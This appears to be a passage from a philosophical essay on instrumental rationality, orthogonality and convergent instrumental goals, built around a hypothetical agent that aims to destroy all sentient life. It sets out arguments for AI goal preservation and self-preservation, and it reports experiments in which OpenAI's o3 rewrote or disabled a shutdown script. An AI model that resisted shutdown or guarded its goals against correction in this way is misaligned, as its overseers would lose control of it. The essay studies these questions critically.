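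*Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* describes a familiar complaint that such theories generate both too many reasons and too few. According to the complaint, Caligula seems to get a reason to torture people for fun, while someone who sees no reason to save a drowning child, even when doing so would require no sacrifice, may not have one. In *Constructing Ourselves as Moral Agents*, Barros (2019) uses the philosophy of language to defend a theory close to Street's against the Caligula case. Barros argues, roughly, that Caligula's approval of torture and our disapproval can contradict each other, although we assess each by the values of the person who holds it. That would explain how we can disagree with Caligula, but it wouldn't show that he has gone wrong by any standard he accepts.

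### Pain on a Tuesday

Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) argues that ideally coherent eccentrics look irrational mainly because we imagine them in too little detail. We picture an ordinary human with one strange preference added, and reasonably suspect that he is confused. Street thinks the appearance of error goes away when we fill in the rest of the agent's psychology.

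She tests this on a case from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit describes a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures in the usual way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose a very painful operation next Tuesday over a much less painful one on Wednesday. When Tuesday arrives, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. He has no false beliefs about Tuesdays, and he knows that he is the one who will feel the pain. Parfit thinks his indifference is irrational. If Parfit is right, an agent can be at fault for what it ultimately cares about, and perhaps the destroyer is.

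Street calls one such person Hortense. She books surgery on a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic, knowing that when the day comes she will be horrified and try to cancel. So she has to plot against her Tuesday self, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital, and that self will know every detail of the plan. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, agrees with Street that Hortense looks more like two agents in conflict in one body than like one agent with an odd preference. An instrumentalist can criticize Hortense because her aims conflict over time, but that criticism doesn't apply to the destroyer, whose aims are consistent over time.

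Street removes the conflict by imagining an agent, Indy, who doesn't mind Tuesday pains even on Tuesdays. A bizarre evolutionary history has given him a weekly cycle, and on Tuesdays he feels pain with the detachment of a Buddhist monk. He doesn't seem irrational at all.

Chappell (2009), in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, replies that Indy isn't really indifferent to Tuesdays. If Indy were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday because pain had stopped bothering him. He cares about distress, which he doesn't feel on Tuesdays. Chappell says a proper test needs an agent whose psychology is the same all week and who cares about the day as such.

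Chappell then offers Indy a choice between two experiences that a machine can give him, intense suffering on a Tuesday while he believes it is Wednesday, or moderate suffering on a Wednesday. If Indy chooses the moderate suffering, he cares about Tuesday suffering after all. If he chooses the intense suffering because it will happen on a Tuesday, he no longer seems sane. Chappell concludes that genuine indifference to future Tuesdays is as irrational as it ever seemed.

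This is a good argument against Street's use of Indy, because it shows that she made the preference look reasonable by changing it into a different one. It doesn't show why the original preference is irrational, and Chappell acknowledges that he relies on intuition for that claim. The intuition presumably comes from the exception being arbitrary, since the experiences differ only in date.

Parfit's man already cares about suffering but leaves some of it out because of a feature that makes no difference to what it is like. The destroyer's aim does not seem arbitrary in this way, because the destroyer has no general concern for living creatures from which it leaves out its victims. A closer parallel would be a destroyer that spared any creature born on a Tuesday. Chappell could fairly call that exemption arbitrary, but the destroyer could get rid of it by killing those creatures too.

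The destroyer exempts itself from its aim of destroying all sentient life. This exemption is a fault if treating oneself as a special case is arbitrary. But anyone who cares more about their own toothache than about a stranger's has the same fault, and the destroyer could correct it by planning to kill itself last.

### Whether understanding other minds requires impartiality

David Pearce, a philosopher who campaigns for the abolition of suffering, thinks that giving one's own preferences extra weight rests on a kind of factual error. In online postings collected as *Less wrong or horribly mistaken?* (2014), he compares Jane, who eats a burger because she wants one, with Jill, who first weighs the cow's much stronger preference not to have its throat cut. He argues that only Jill is ideally rational. In his view, each of us seems to be at the centre of the world because evolution favoured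 animals that saw things that way, but scientists have found no such centre. Jane gives her own preference more weight only because she can feel it directly, and so she mistakes a limit on her knowledge for a fact about what matters.

Pearce says this argument doesn't depend on moral realism, the view that moral facts exist independently of what anyone thinks or wants. He compares the cow's preference to the preference Jill will have as a pensioner. Young Jill can't feel her older self's wish not to be poor either, yet it would be irrational of her to raid her savings as though that wish didn't exist.

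But Jane can agree that she isn't the centre of the universe and that the cow's preference is stronger than hers, and still eat the burger without contradicting herself. She needs only to want it, not to believe that her wants are cosmically important. The pension analogy is also weaker than it looks, because young Jill will become the pensioner and benefit from her savings, whereas Jane will never become the cow. Henry Sidgwick thought that common sense treats the distinction between one individual and another as "real and fundamental", and Pearce would need to show that this distinction isn't.

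Pearce also argues that someone who enjoys watching animals squirm has misrepresented what they are going through, because there is nothing enjoyable about being panic-stricken. The pleasure comes from chemicals in the watcher's own brain and distorts his idea of the victim's experience. In Pearce's view, anyone who represented that experience accurately would find it as awful as the victim does. He therefore thinks there couldn't be a "Cow Satan", a being that fully understood cows and tormented them anyway. He points to mirror-touch synaesthetes, who feel a touch on their own bodies when they see someone else touched, and asks why they don't go around harming one another.

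Pearce may be right that nobody can fully imagine agony without feeling some urge to end it. But that urge would interfere with Caligula's aim more than the destroyer's, because the destroyer takes no pleasure in suffering and could end it by killing the victim quickly. To be restrained, the destroyer would have to share its victims' wish to live. Even then, it could feel that wish without giving it equal weight, just as a parent may feel his child's terror of the needle and still hold her down for the injection.

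Knowing about a mental state probably doesn't require feeling it, either. A doctor can know that her patient is in agony, what is causing it and how badly he wants it to stop, without being in agony herself. Perhaps she could learn something more only by feeling it, in which case a destroyer incapable of such feelings would lack some knowledge. But lacking knowledge is an epistemic fault only if the agent has mishandled evidence it had. Pearce himself allows for "narrow" superintelligences that would turn cows and humans into paperclips with no insight into what this was like for them. He also can't rule out that a mind that understood everyone perfectly would convert us all into matter arranged to feel as much bliss as possible. That might be impartial, but it would hardly reassure people who want to go on living as human beings.

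### Starting from curiosity

Richard Carrier, a historian and philosopher, tries to derive ethics from curiosity instead of empathy. He imagines a sentient computer that values only knowing whether anything is worth valuing. It can't reliably find out without knowledge and sound reasoning, so it comes to value those as well. It then compares possible worlds where it would find life satisfying with worlds where nothing would satisfy it. Carrier argues that it would recognise the satisfying worlds as better and adopt a satisfying life as an aim. He thinks it would then choose to be compassionate, because compassion would let it share other people's joys without giving up any pleasure it could otherwise have.

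The early steps are ordinary means-end reasoning and seem fine. The step to a satisfying life is different because the computer so far wants only to answer a question. It might enjoy satisfaction if it had it, but that doesn't make satisfaction something it wants now. Similarly, a non-smoker might know that he would enjoy cigarettes once addicted, yet not want to start. Carrier himself accepts that one can persuade people to value something only by appealing to values they already have.

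The destroyer also starts from a different place than the computer, because it already has a final end and wants knowledge to serve that end. It would investigate whether anything was worth valuing only if the answer might help it kill. Even if it had Carrier's curiosity and a wish for a satisfying life, it would lose more than it gained by becoming compassionate. Someone who shares other creatures' joys would normally share their suffering too, and the destroyer would have to give up any satisfaction it gets from destroying them. Carrier's argument works best for agents whose pleasures are compatible with other people's lives, as most people's are.

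### Knowing that it is wrong

Suppose there are moral truths, and the destroyer knows all of them, including that killing everyone is wrong. Would this knowledge move it to stop? According to motivational internalism, anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong has some motivation not to do it, at least if she is rational. According to externalism, she is motivated only if she also has a separate desire, such as a desire to do what is right.

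Smith defends internalism with an example about voting. Suppose someone plans to vote for one party because she thinks it is right, and you convince her that she ought to vote for the other. If she is a good and strong-willed person, her motivation will change along with her judgment. Internalists can explain this easily. Smith argues that externalists have to say she was moved all along by a general desire to do whatever is right, whereas a good person cares directly about things like justice and other people's welfare. Because this argument is about how good people are motivated, it doesn't cover the destroyer.

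Externalists reply by pointing to the amoralist, who agrees that what he is doing is wrong but doesn't care. R. M. Hare answered that such a person uses "wrong" as though it were in quotation marks, to mean what other people call wrong. If Hare is right, a destroyer that calls killing everyone wrong but is unmoved by this believes only that other people call it wrong.

Neither view gives an instrumentalist much help. If externalism is true, the destroyer can know every moral truth and carry on without any error in its reasoning. If internalism is true and the destroyer has no motivation to stop, it must lack the moral belief, and a critic would have to show that the destroyer's evidence supports that belief. Evidence that persuades people with sympathies and moral feelings might not persuade an agent that has neither. The critic would also be assuming that some moral facts hold whatever anyone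 wants, an assumption the instrumentalist hoped to avoid. And internalists usually claim only that a moral judgment provides *some* motivation, which a stronger desire could outweigh.

The mathematician Olle Häggström argues in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that moral truth would redirect every sufficiently intelligent agent only if there is an objectively true morality, any such agent can learn what it is, and anyone who learns it must act on it. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical that all three conditions hold but gives the combination a probability above zero. Even if they do hold, the outcome depends on what the true morality is. If it requires maximising pleasure, a superintelligent machine might have strong moral reasons to replace human beings with something that feels more pleasure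 per kilogram.

### Whether intelligence constrains final ends

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. If it is true, greater intelligence wouldn't be enough to make the destroyer give up its aim.

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong points out that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants above all to be less intelligent won't stay intelligent for long, and no agent could function if it needed five planets' worth of material to write down its goal. So he excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complex to use. Neither exclusion appears to rule out the destroyer's aim.

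For the goals that remain, Armstrong explains what someone who denies the thesis would have to believe. If the goal is to destroy all other sentient life, the denier must say that no efficient agent with this goal could exist in our world, so every attempt to produce one would fail. Neither a being with unlimited intelligence and resources nor a highly motivated human society with a million years to try could design one, and neither evolution nor any form of training could produce one. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong, and they do seem hard to believe given how efficiently some people have pursued dreadful ends. But by "intelligence" he means efficiency in achieving goals, and he deliberately leaves moral realism aside. Someone who thinks that real intelligence includes moral insight could accept everything he says about efficiency.

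Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon make an objection of this kind in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), which Häggström summarises and answers. The usual argument that AI could destroy humanity has two premises: superintelligent AI may arrive and escape our control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon say the premises use "intelligence" in different senses. The first premise concerns general intelligence, which covers everything people can think about, including ethics. The second holds only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to pursue a given goal. They argue that a generally intelligent machine could reflect on its goals and would see that killing everyone for the sake of paperclips was wrong.

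Müller and Cannon illustrate this with a superintelligent machine whose goal is to win at the board game Go. People who worry about AI readily suppose that the machine might think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", or that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon object that it is arbitrary to allow the machine these thoughts but not the thought that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal.

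Häggström agrees that the machine can consider all these thoughts, but says it needn't accept them all. A more intelligent agent is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. If "better" means "better for winning at Go", then the claim about promises is also false, other things being equal, and a very intelligent machine will reject it. We could instead define "better" by some outside standard, such as the Ten Commandments. The machine could then agree that killing people violates the commandments, but still see no reason to obey them.

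People who reflect on their goals have many desires to compare. A contributor to *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, an online discussion of the same dispute, suggests that ethical reasoning consists of weighing desires against each other and can't create new ones. The destroyer has only one final desire, so on this view no amount of reflection would give it anything to weigh that desire against.

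The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip-making machine couldn't rise above its narrow outlook and switch to a worthier goal. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had never really been paperclips, but something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier". He later acknowledged that this answer assumes highly intelligent agents can have fixed final goals, which is part of what he was defending. Likewise, stipulating that the destroyer's aim is fixed doesn't show that such an agent is possible.

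Petersen suggests how reasoning might change a final goal. Most goals are vague. A machine told to maximise paperclips has to decide whether staples count, and whether a paperclip counts if it is too small to clip any paper. Nobody could program in all the answers, so the machine must work them out itself. This seems impossible for a final goal, because any deeper standard the machine used to revise the goal would be its real final goal, and without a standard it wouldn't be learning anything. Petersen proposes that the machine look for coherence among everything it believes and wants, with every goal open to revision. He thinks this is how people come to have better final goals, as Scrooge does when he comes to value cheer more than money.

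Petersen then argues that looking for coherence leads to ethics. An intelligent program can be copied and altered so easily that there will be no sharp line between its future self and its descendants, or between itself and the designers whose purposes it carries on. There is also no sharp line between the designers and other people. So the program will have to take account of everyone's goals when it works out its own, and Petersen thinks that reasoning coherently over all creatures' goals is plausibly the same thing as ethical reasoning.

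The destroyer's aim is vague in the way Petersen describes, because the destroyer will have to decide whether insects, embryos and simulated minds are sentient. But it can decide which beings are sentient without reconsidering whether to destroy them. Petersen's later steps also depend on there being no sharp lines between agents. Things can still differ greatly without a sharp line between them, as a child and an adult do, so the destroyer could accept that no sharp line separates it from other agents and still regard most creatures as distinct from itself. Petersen gives only about a 30 per cent chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical, and he accepts that his argument might not apply at all to a machine with a simple, exactly specified goal.

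### Why a rational agent would keep its aim

Bostrom thinks the destroyer's reason for keeping its aim also applies to many agents with other final goals, because they too will achieve more of what they want if they go on wanting it. Protecting one's goals would then be what he calls a convergent instrumental goal, one that is useful for a wide range of final ends. Gallow offers some support from decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence*, where he finds that instrumental rationality favours choices that preserve an agent's intrinsic desires, even if those desires are picked at random.

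For example, suppose again that there are ten other creatures and that the destroyer's utility is minus the number of survivors. On Monday it can press a button that would turn it into a rescuer, whose utility is the number of survivors. All ten will live if it presses the button and die if it doesn't.

| | Don't press | Press |
|---|---|---|
| By the utility it has on Monday | 0 | −10 |
| By the utility it would have afterwards | 0 | +10 |

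On Monday the destroyer wants creatures dead, so it decides by the first row and doesn't press the button. An agent that decided by the second row would press it, but would prefer a button that gave it an aim that was always satisfied, whatever happened to anyone. The second row is also suspect because it compares numbers on two different scales, and we have no way to convert between them. The general rule against changing one's own aim has exceptions, such as when a stronger agent threatens the destroyer's project unless it changes its aim.

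In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) challenge the idea that rationality requires an agent to protect its goals. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal never fails to take the means to a goal it has at the time. In one of their examples, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she decides to give up this goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a slice. Nobody offered her cake on Monday, and by Tuesday eating it was no longer her goal, so by their argument she was never instrumentally irrational.

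The natural answer is Monday night, when she still had the goal and chose to do something that would defeat it. The paper calls this the delay objection. Its reply is that agents normally mustn't give up the means they will need later, but the goal itself is a special case, because an agent that gives up its goal no longer has that goal at the time of the failure. In an online discussion of the paper, Southan adds that keeping a goal usually helps to achieve it. The claim is only that instrumental rationality doesn't forbid giving it up.

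A critic in the same discussion pursues the objection with a slightly simplified version of another of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows she will lose interest overnight unless she presses a button to preserve her goal, and she doesn't press it. The critic points out that instrumental irrationality consists in failing to take the necessary means to one's goal, not in failing to achieve it, and that one can fail to take those means before the goal is out of reach. When Marian decides not to press the button, she still wants the wall blue and knows that it won't be blue unless she presses it.

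The critic seems right about deliberate choices like Marian's. If she still intends to paint the wall but won't do what she knows this requires, her attitudes conflict at that moment, whatever she wants the next day. But the paper has a point about agents whose goals lapse. On the wide-scope reading of the instrumental requirement, someone who no longer intends an end is not at fault for neglecting the means to it. An agent that lost its destructive aim would therefore not be at fault for failing to pursue it.

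If Southan and his colleagues are right, the destroyer may either give up its aim or keep it without any instrumental fault. If their critic is right, the result is worse for instrumentalist ethics, because a destroyer that still intended to kill everyone would be acting irrationally if it pressed the button and became a rescuer, and an instrumentalist would have to criticise it for reforming.

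## The argument that any goal-directed agent must preserve itself

An agent that keeps its destructive aim may still need other things to achieve it, most obviously its own survival, since it must be alive to build a weapon. If every agent with a goal must preserve itself, then even a destructive agent has to want something besides destruction, and a critic could try to reason with it by appealing to its interest in survival.

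The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made the argument about machines in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He held that advanced AI systems would have certain "drives", including one towards self-preservation, unless something explicitly counteracted them. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, illustrates the idea with a chess program whose only purpose is to win. It can't win if someone switches it off during the game, so it has a reason to prevent that. Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, put the point more briefly in *Human Compatible* (2019): nobody can fetch the coffee once they are dead. The same is true of making paperclips, adds Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*

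Bostrom avoids the word "drive", because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. Most people have a reason to file their tax returns, since not filing causes trouble that gets in the way of other things they want, but nobody has a drive to do it. In his version, survival is a convergent instrumental goal, just as protecting one's final ends is. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. An agent has a final end that its own future actions could help to bring about.
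2. It can perform those actions only if it is still alive (or, if it is a machine, still running).
3. So its end is more likely to be achieved if it survives than if it dies.
4. A rational agent has a reason to do what makes its end more likely.
5. So a rational agent has a reason to keep itself alive.

These premises don't require the agent to enjoy life or fear death. Bostrom says that even agents that don't value their own survival for its own sake would, under a fairly wide range of conditions, care about it to some degree as a means to their goals.

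The weak step is from 2 to 3. A dead agent can do nothing more, but its death may itself achieve something, and others may carry on without it. If you want your mother to have coffee and your brother will bring it if you don't, she can have her coffee even if you're dead. The argument therefore works only when this condition holds, where E is the agent's end:

P(E if the agent survives) > P(E if the agent dies)

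### A suicide mission and a project lasting centuries

Suppose the destroyer has a bomb and there are ten other creatures left. If it sets the bomb off from a safe distance, it has a 0.5 chance of killing all ten. If it carries the bomb in, the chance is 0.9, but it will certainly die. Either way, failure leaves all ten alive. If its utility is minus the number of survivors, the two plans are worth:

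- Survive: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−10) = −5
- Sacrifice itself: 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−10) = −1

The destroyer should sacrifice itself. If it refused in order to save its own life, instrumentalist ethics would count that as a fault, because the destroyer values its life only as a means.

The answer changes if a surviving destroyer can try again. Suppose each attempt from a distance has a 0.5 chance of success, whatever happened in earlier attempts. The chance of at least one success is then 0.75 with two attempts, 0.875 with three and about 0.94 with four. So if the agent expects to get at least four attempts, it should keep its distance. The probability of success given survival has to include everything the agent might do with the rest of its life, which often makes survival more useful than it first appears.

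Now suppose the destroyer's weapon will take 300 years to build and nobody else will finish it if the destroyer dies. With a 1% risk of dying each year, the destroyer has about a 5% chance of living to complete it. Reducing the yearly risk to 0.1% would raise that chance to about 74%. Precautions that achieved this would be worth taking even if they made the project take several times as long, provided the destroyer didn't mind the delay.

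This destroyer will act much like an agent that loves life, avoiding needless fights and keeping away from cliffs. But if firing the finished weapon means standing next to it and dying, the destroyer has no reason to hesitate, because it had a reason to live only while there was work left for it to do.

### Ends that the agent's death would serve

Gallow mentions an agent whose only goal is to kill itself and which can do so at once, so it has no reason to preserve itself. An agent that wants to end all sentient life, including its own, has the same reason to stay alive as the destroyer while other creatures remain and it is needed to kill them. Once they are dead, it has reason to kill itself, because its own life is the only one left to end.

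Many ends can also be achieved by successors. A revolutionary may accept execution if she is confident that her comrades will win without her. Bostrom notes that software agents might copy themselves exactly or switch bodies easily, so preserving one particular body or program would matter little to them as long as something with the same goals carried on. If the destroyer has built a machine with a 0.90 chance of finishing the job alone, and a 0.92 chance with the destroyer there to repair it, the destroyer's survival adds only 0.02 to the chance of success.

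However, if the destroyer makes a sentient copy of itself as a successor, it has created one more creature that it wants dead. If the copy wants to destroy all sentient life other than itself, it will want to kill the original too, and it will have no reason to kill itself once all other sentient life is gone. So the destroyer would do better to leave its project to a machine that isn't sentient.

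Even after killing its last victim, the destroyer would have a reason to stay alive if there were a tiny chance of finding something else to kill, because it has no other use for its time. Bostrom discusses a similar agent that wants only to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep checking that there were 32 and that each met the specification. Each check would be less useful than the one before, but the agent would go on checking if it had nothing better to do. Likewise, the destroyer might search for creatures in hiding, or stand guard in case sentient life evolved again.

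If that chance fell to zero, the destroyer would be indifferent between living and dying. It would also be indifferent if it cared only about how many creatures were alive on a fixed date that had passed. Most people in its position would still want to live because survival is usually one of their final ends, but the destroyer has no such end, even after achieving its aim.

### Useful things that aren't worth pursuing

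Even when survival would help an agent, it doesn't follow that the agent should try to secure it. Gallow thinks Bostrom's thesis conflates the claim that certain things would be useful to almost any agent that had them with the claim that almost any agent would be rational to pursue them. Being a billionaire might help Gallow pursue his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take to get it, and he might well fail.

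Survival can be like this for the destroyer. Suppose it will certainly fail if it dies before it can use its weapon. It has an 80% chance of living long enough to use the weapon, which then has a 50% chance of working. Building a shelter with some of the weapon's steel would raise its chance of living long enough to 90% but lower the weapon's chance of working to 40%.

- Without the shelter: 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40
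- With the shelter: 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36

The destroyer needs to be alive to succeed, and the shelter would make it more likely to survive, but the destroyer shouldn't build it.

Some people have suggested to Gallow that such precautions would have low costs for a superintelligent agent. He answers that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so calling the costs low assumes something about the agent's desires, which the argument was supposed to avoid.

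Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, draws the same distinction between what would help an agent and what it will pursue. He says money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. The destroyer has no such scruples, so its only reason to neglect its own safety is that it could kill more by spending the effort on something else.

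Thorstad adds that it matters how far an agent will go. Many people pursue money, few would rob a bank for it, and almost nobody seeks control over all of humanity. In the five-step argument, "the agent will try to survive" could similarly mean either that it looks both ways before crossing the road or that it kills everyone who might someday threaten it.

### What it is to promote a goal

Premise 4 assumes that an agent has a reason to do what promotes its end. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that this idea is harder to make precise than it seems. On the natural account, an act promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely, but the account still needs a baseline for comparison.

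On one account, an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved than if the agent did nothing. Sharadin imagines a job applicant named Artie, who will get a post at Princeton if he does nothing and will be rejected if he does anything, such as following up on his application. Doing nothing clearly promotes Artie's goal. But it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does, so on this account it doesn't promote the goal.

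Another answer is that an act promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely than it was just before the act. Suppose Artie has the job and wants tenure. His chance of getting it is 0.95 if he publishes regularly, 0.75 if he publishes sporadically and 0.001 if he never publishes. He is conscientious and will probably publish regularly, so his overall chance is already about 0.91. By this account, publishing sporadically would set his goal back, since 0.75 is less than 0.91. Sharadin finds that absurd, because publishing sporadically is far better for Artie than not publishing.

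He concludes that people who explain promotion by probability should always compare one act with another. Publishing sporadically promotes Artie's goal when the alternative is never publishing, but not when the alternative is publishing regularly. In general, doing X rather than Y promotes a goal if the goal is more likely given X than given Y.

Some claims about what an agent has reason to do are much less alarming once the alternative is stated. In Sharadin's example, Brett has a reason to cook and eat people rather than poison, whatever he wants (unless he wants to die), but he is dangerous only if he is likely to face that choice. Sharadin uses the example against the claim that superintelligent agents would have reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources. Acquiring extreme resources rather than none would promote almost any goal, but agents will rarely face that choice. Acquiring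 extreme resources rather than moderate ones doesn't promote every goal, since someone who wants a stick of gum is just as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million.

The case for survival holds up better. The natural comparison is between surviving and dying, a choice agents face whenever a car comes towards them, and surviving makes success more likely for most ends that take time. But Sharadin's point still applies to *how* an agent protects itself. Hiding in a bunker for a century may promote the destroyer's aim if the alternative is dying, but may not if the alternative is locking the door.

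Sharadin also considers an account on which an act promotes a goal by making the world more like the goal. Counting one more grain of sand, for example, promotes the goal of counting every grain on the beach. On this account, staying alive doesn't by itself promote the destroyer's aim, because a world with ten victims is no closer to being empty of victims if the destroyer is alive than if the destroyer is dead. But then buying flour doesn't promote the goal of baking a cake either, since flour in the cupboard isn't much like a cake. Sharadin notes that defenders of this account usually add that raising a goal's probability also promotes it, which makes comparisons necessary again.

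### Agents with random desires

If survival is useful for most ends, then an agent whose ends we know nothing about should probably try to survive. Gallow tests this kind of claim with decision theory. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and represents her desires by a number for each way the world might turn out, with higher numbers for worlds she likes better. He then supposes that someone picks these numbers at random, subject to three conditions:

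- Before we learn anything about Sia, we expect her to like every possible world equally well.
- She is as likely to rate a world some amount above that expected level as the same amount below it.
- Learning how much she likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much she likes others.

Sia is instrumentally rational, so she chooses whichever act has the highest expected utility for her. Gallow proves that for any two acts in a one-off decision, however complicated, she is as likely to prefer the first as the second. This is because each set of desires has an equally probable mirror image, in which she dislikes everything she liked, to the same degree. If the original Sia prefers act A to act B, her mirror image prefers B to A. The destroyer and the rescuer with the opposite utilities are a pair of this kind. So if Sia's only options are an act that preserves her life and an act that ends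 it, she is equally likely to prefer either one.

With more than two options, she needn't be equally likely to choose each one. But Gallow shows that if there are n options, each has at least this probability of being her choice:

1/2ⁿ⁻¹

This lower bound is 25% for three options, 12.5% for four and about 0.2% for ten. With three options, A, B and C, A has a 50% chance of beating each of the others. If these chances were unrelated, like two coin tosses, A would beat both 25% of the time. But if A beats B, that is some evidence that Sia likes A a lot, which makes A more likely to beat C as well, so the true figure is at least 25%.

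The bound depends on the decision being what Gallow calls a "grand world" decision, where the description of an outcome includes which act Sia chose. She can therefore care about the act itself as well as its consequences. However useful staying alive may be, we can then never rule out that she would prefer the option that kills her.

Gallow does find some biases. If we also assume that Sia's desires follow a bell curve, she is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. When an act might lead to many different worlds, its expected utility is an average over all of them. Averages are rarely extreme, so such an act is less often the best (or the worst) available. This bias doesn't obviously favour survival. Gallow says that if Sia is highly disruptive, the future may be *less* predictable when she protects her life than when she ends it.

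Sia is also biased towards acts that keep more choices open. Suppose she is offered five prizes, one a day, and can either take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If each prize is equally likely to be her favourite, there is only a one in five chance that she wants the first, so she will probably wait. Gallow finds this bias both in agents that commit to a whole plan in advance and in agents that decide step by step while predicting their own later choices.

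This need not be a bias towards survival, even though dead agents make no choices. Gallow's counterexample is a game of Russian roulette. Sia can take a safe option, which certainly keeps her alive and ends the game, or pull the trigger, with a one in six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again, for at most ten rounds. She therefore has eleven possible plans: stop at once, or pull the trigger up to some number of times from one to ten. Ten of these plans begin with pulling the trigger. If she is equally likely to adopt any of the eleven, she will probably play, even though an agent that plays four rounds has less than an even chance of surviving them.

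Sia favours acts that *might* lead to more choices, and some of those acts might kill her. The example is rather artificial, though, because the safe option ends the game and leaves her nothing further to choose. In real life, someone who declines to play Russian roulette usually has many choices ahead of her. So Gallow has shown that keeping choices open can conflict with staying alive, but not that it often does.

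He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". People asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, because they prefer round numbers, but they are still unlikely to say 500,000,000.

### Whether random desires are a fair test

Gallow's most questionable condition is that we can infer nothing about how much an agent likes one world from how much it likes another. In the example of the ten potential victims, knowing that an agent would love a world with no survivors would not help us predict what it thinks of a world with one. Even two worlds that differ only in the position of a leaf would get unrelated ratings. With real ends, an agent that would love to kill all ten would normally be pleased to kill nine, which is why it can make progress towards its aim in stages. Survival is especially useful to agents with projects of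 this kind, so random sampling may understate how often survival is useful to agents with recognisable ends.

Gallow could reply that "recognisable" means recognisable to humans. He thinks it is a mistake to project human desires onto an alien intelligence, and if any desires are possible, most may well have no pattern that we would notice. That reply seems fair if the question is about all possible agents, but less convincing if it is about agents that someone might actually build or meet.

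Tarsney also imagines an agent with random ends, but he assumes less than Gallow. He assumes that the agent is no more likely beforehand to favour one outcome than another, that no set of ends is ruled out, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything. He doesn't assume that its ratings of different outcomes are independent. He then argues that a dead agent has only one possible future, the one in which it does nothing. A living agent could get the same future by doing nothing, and has other options as well. So survival should never be worse than death and will usually be better.

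This contradicts Gallow's even odds only if being alive and idle is the same outcome as being dead. Gallow treats these as different outcomes, and a random agent might strongly prefer being dead. Tarsney admits that treating them as the same takes "a modicum of idealization". This seems reasonable for the destroyer, which doesn't care whether it is alive, as long as it doesn't affect anyone else by being alive and idle. The idealisation fails in the bomb case, because carrying the bomb in gives the destroyer a 0.9 chance of success that it can't have if it survives.

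A different objection is that nobody picks an agent's desires at random. Gallow acknowledges that an AI system trained for a task might be more likely to want to perform that task than to want anything else, but he sets the worry aside. Thorstad similarly objects to arguments that ignore the designers of AI systems. He says we want to know what will happen given the choices designers make, not what might happen if they used no judgment.

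Tests of AI systems suggest that whether they resist shutdown depends heavily on their training. Chin describes experiments that Palisade Research, an AI risk organisation, ran in 2025. Models solved maths problems after being warned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. When not told to allow the shutdown, OpenAI's o3 rewrote or disabled the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs. When told to allow it, o3 still interfered with the script in 7 of 100. Claude and Gemini models almost always let the shutdown go ahead under the same conditions. All of these models were pursuing the same task, so having a goal can't fully explain o3's resistance.

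Neither objection matters much for the destroyer, because we know its goal and can ask directly whether it is more likely to be achieved if the destroyer survives. Random sampling is a way to predict the behavior of agents whose goals are unknown, and it can't establish whether an agent with a known goal is rational to protect itself.

### Counting the ways to stay switched on

Some mathematical results seem to give stronger support to the argument for self-preservation. Thorstad examines a well-known set of theorems from Alexander Turner and colleagues' *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In one example, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right or shut down. Each room contains several places that the agent can move between, while shutdown is a single state that it can never leave.

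To simplify the reasoning, suppose that the rooms contain four places where the agent could settle, and that the four places and the shutdown state are each equally likely to be what it values most. Then it will avoid shutdown in four cases out of five. More generally, if we shuffle the values attached to the states, under most shuffles the agent does better by going where there are more states to choose from. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents of this kind tend to avoid shutdown.

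Thorstad replies by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep. The agent can move freely around Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland has twenty states and the rooms still have four, then by the same reasoning the agent goes to Dreamland in twenty cases out of twenty-four.

Perhaps a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much alike and would value them much as it valued shutdown. But then we can't predict what an agent will do by counting states, so the original conclusion about shutdown is doubtful too. Or the agent might really go to Dreamland, in which case people worried about an agent that resists shutdown could offer it Dreamland instead.

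Dreamland gives the destroyer no reason to preserve itself. The same ten creatures live whether it shuts down or spends eternity counting sheep, so it is indifferent between the two, however many kinds of sheep there are to count. The number of states would matter only if some of them contained fewer survivors.

Thorstad makes a related point about someone who meets an old lady and could help, mug, insult or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the values of these acts rank something other than helping highest, but that is no reason to expect a decent person to attack her, because a decent person's values aren't assigned at random. The destroyer's aren't either. Thorstad also points out that the theorems are compatible with an agent shutting itself down if it regards shutdown as best.

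### When survival predicts behaviour

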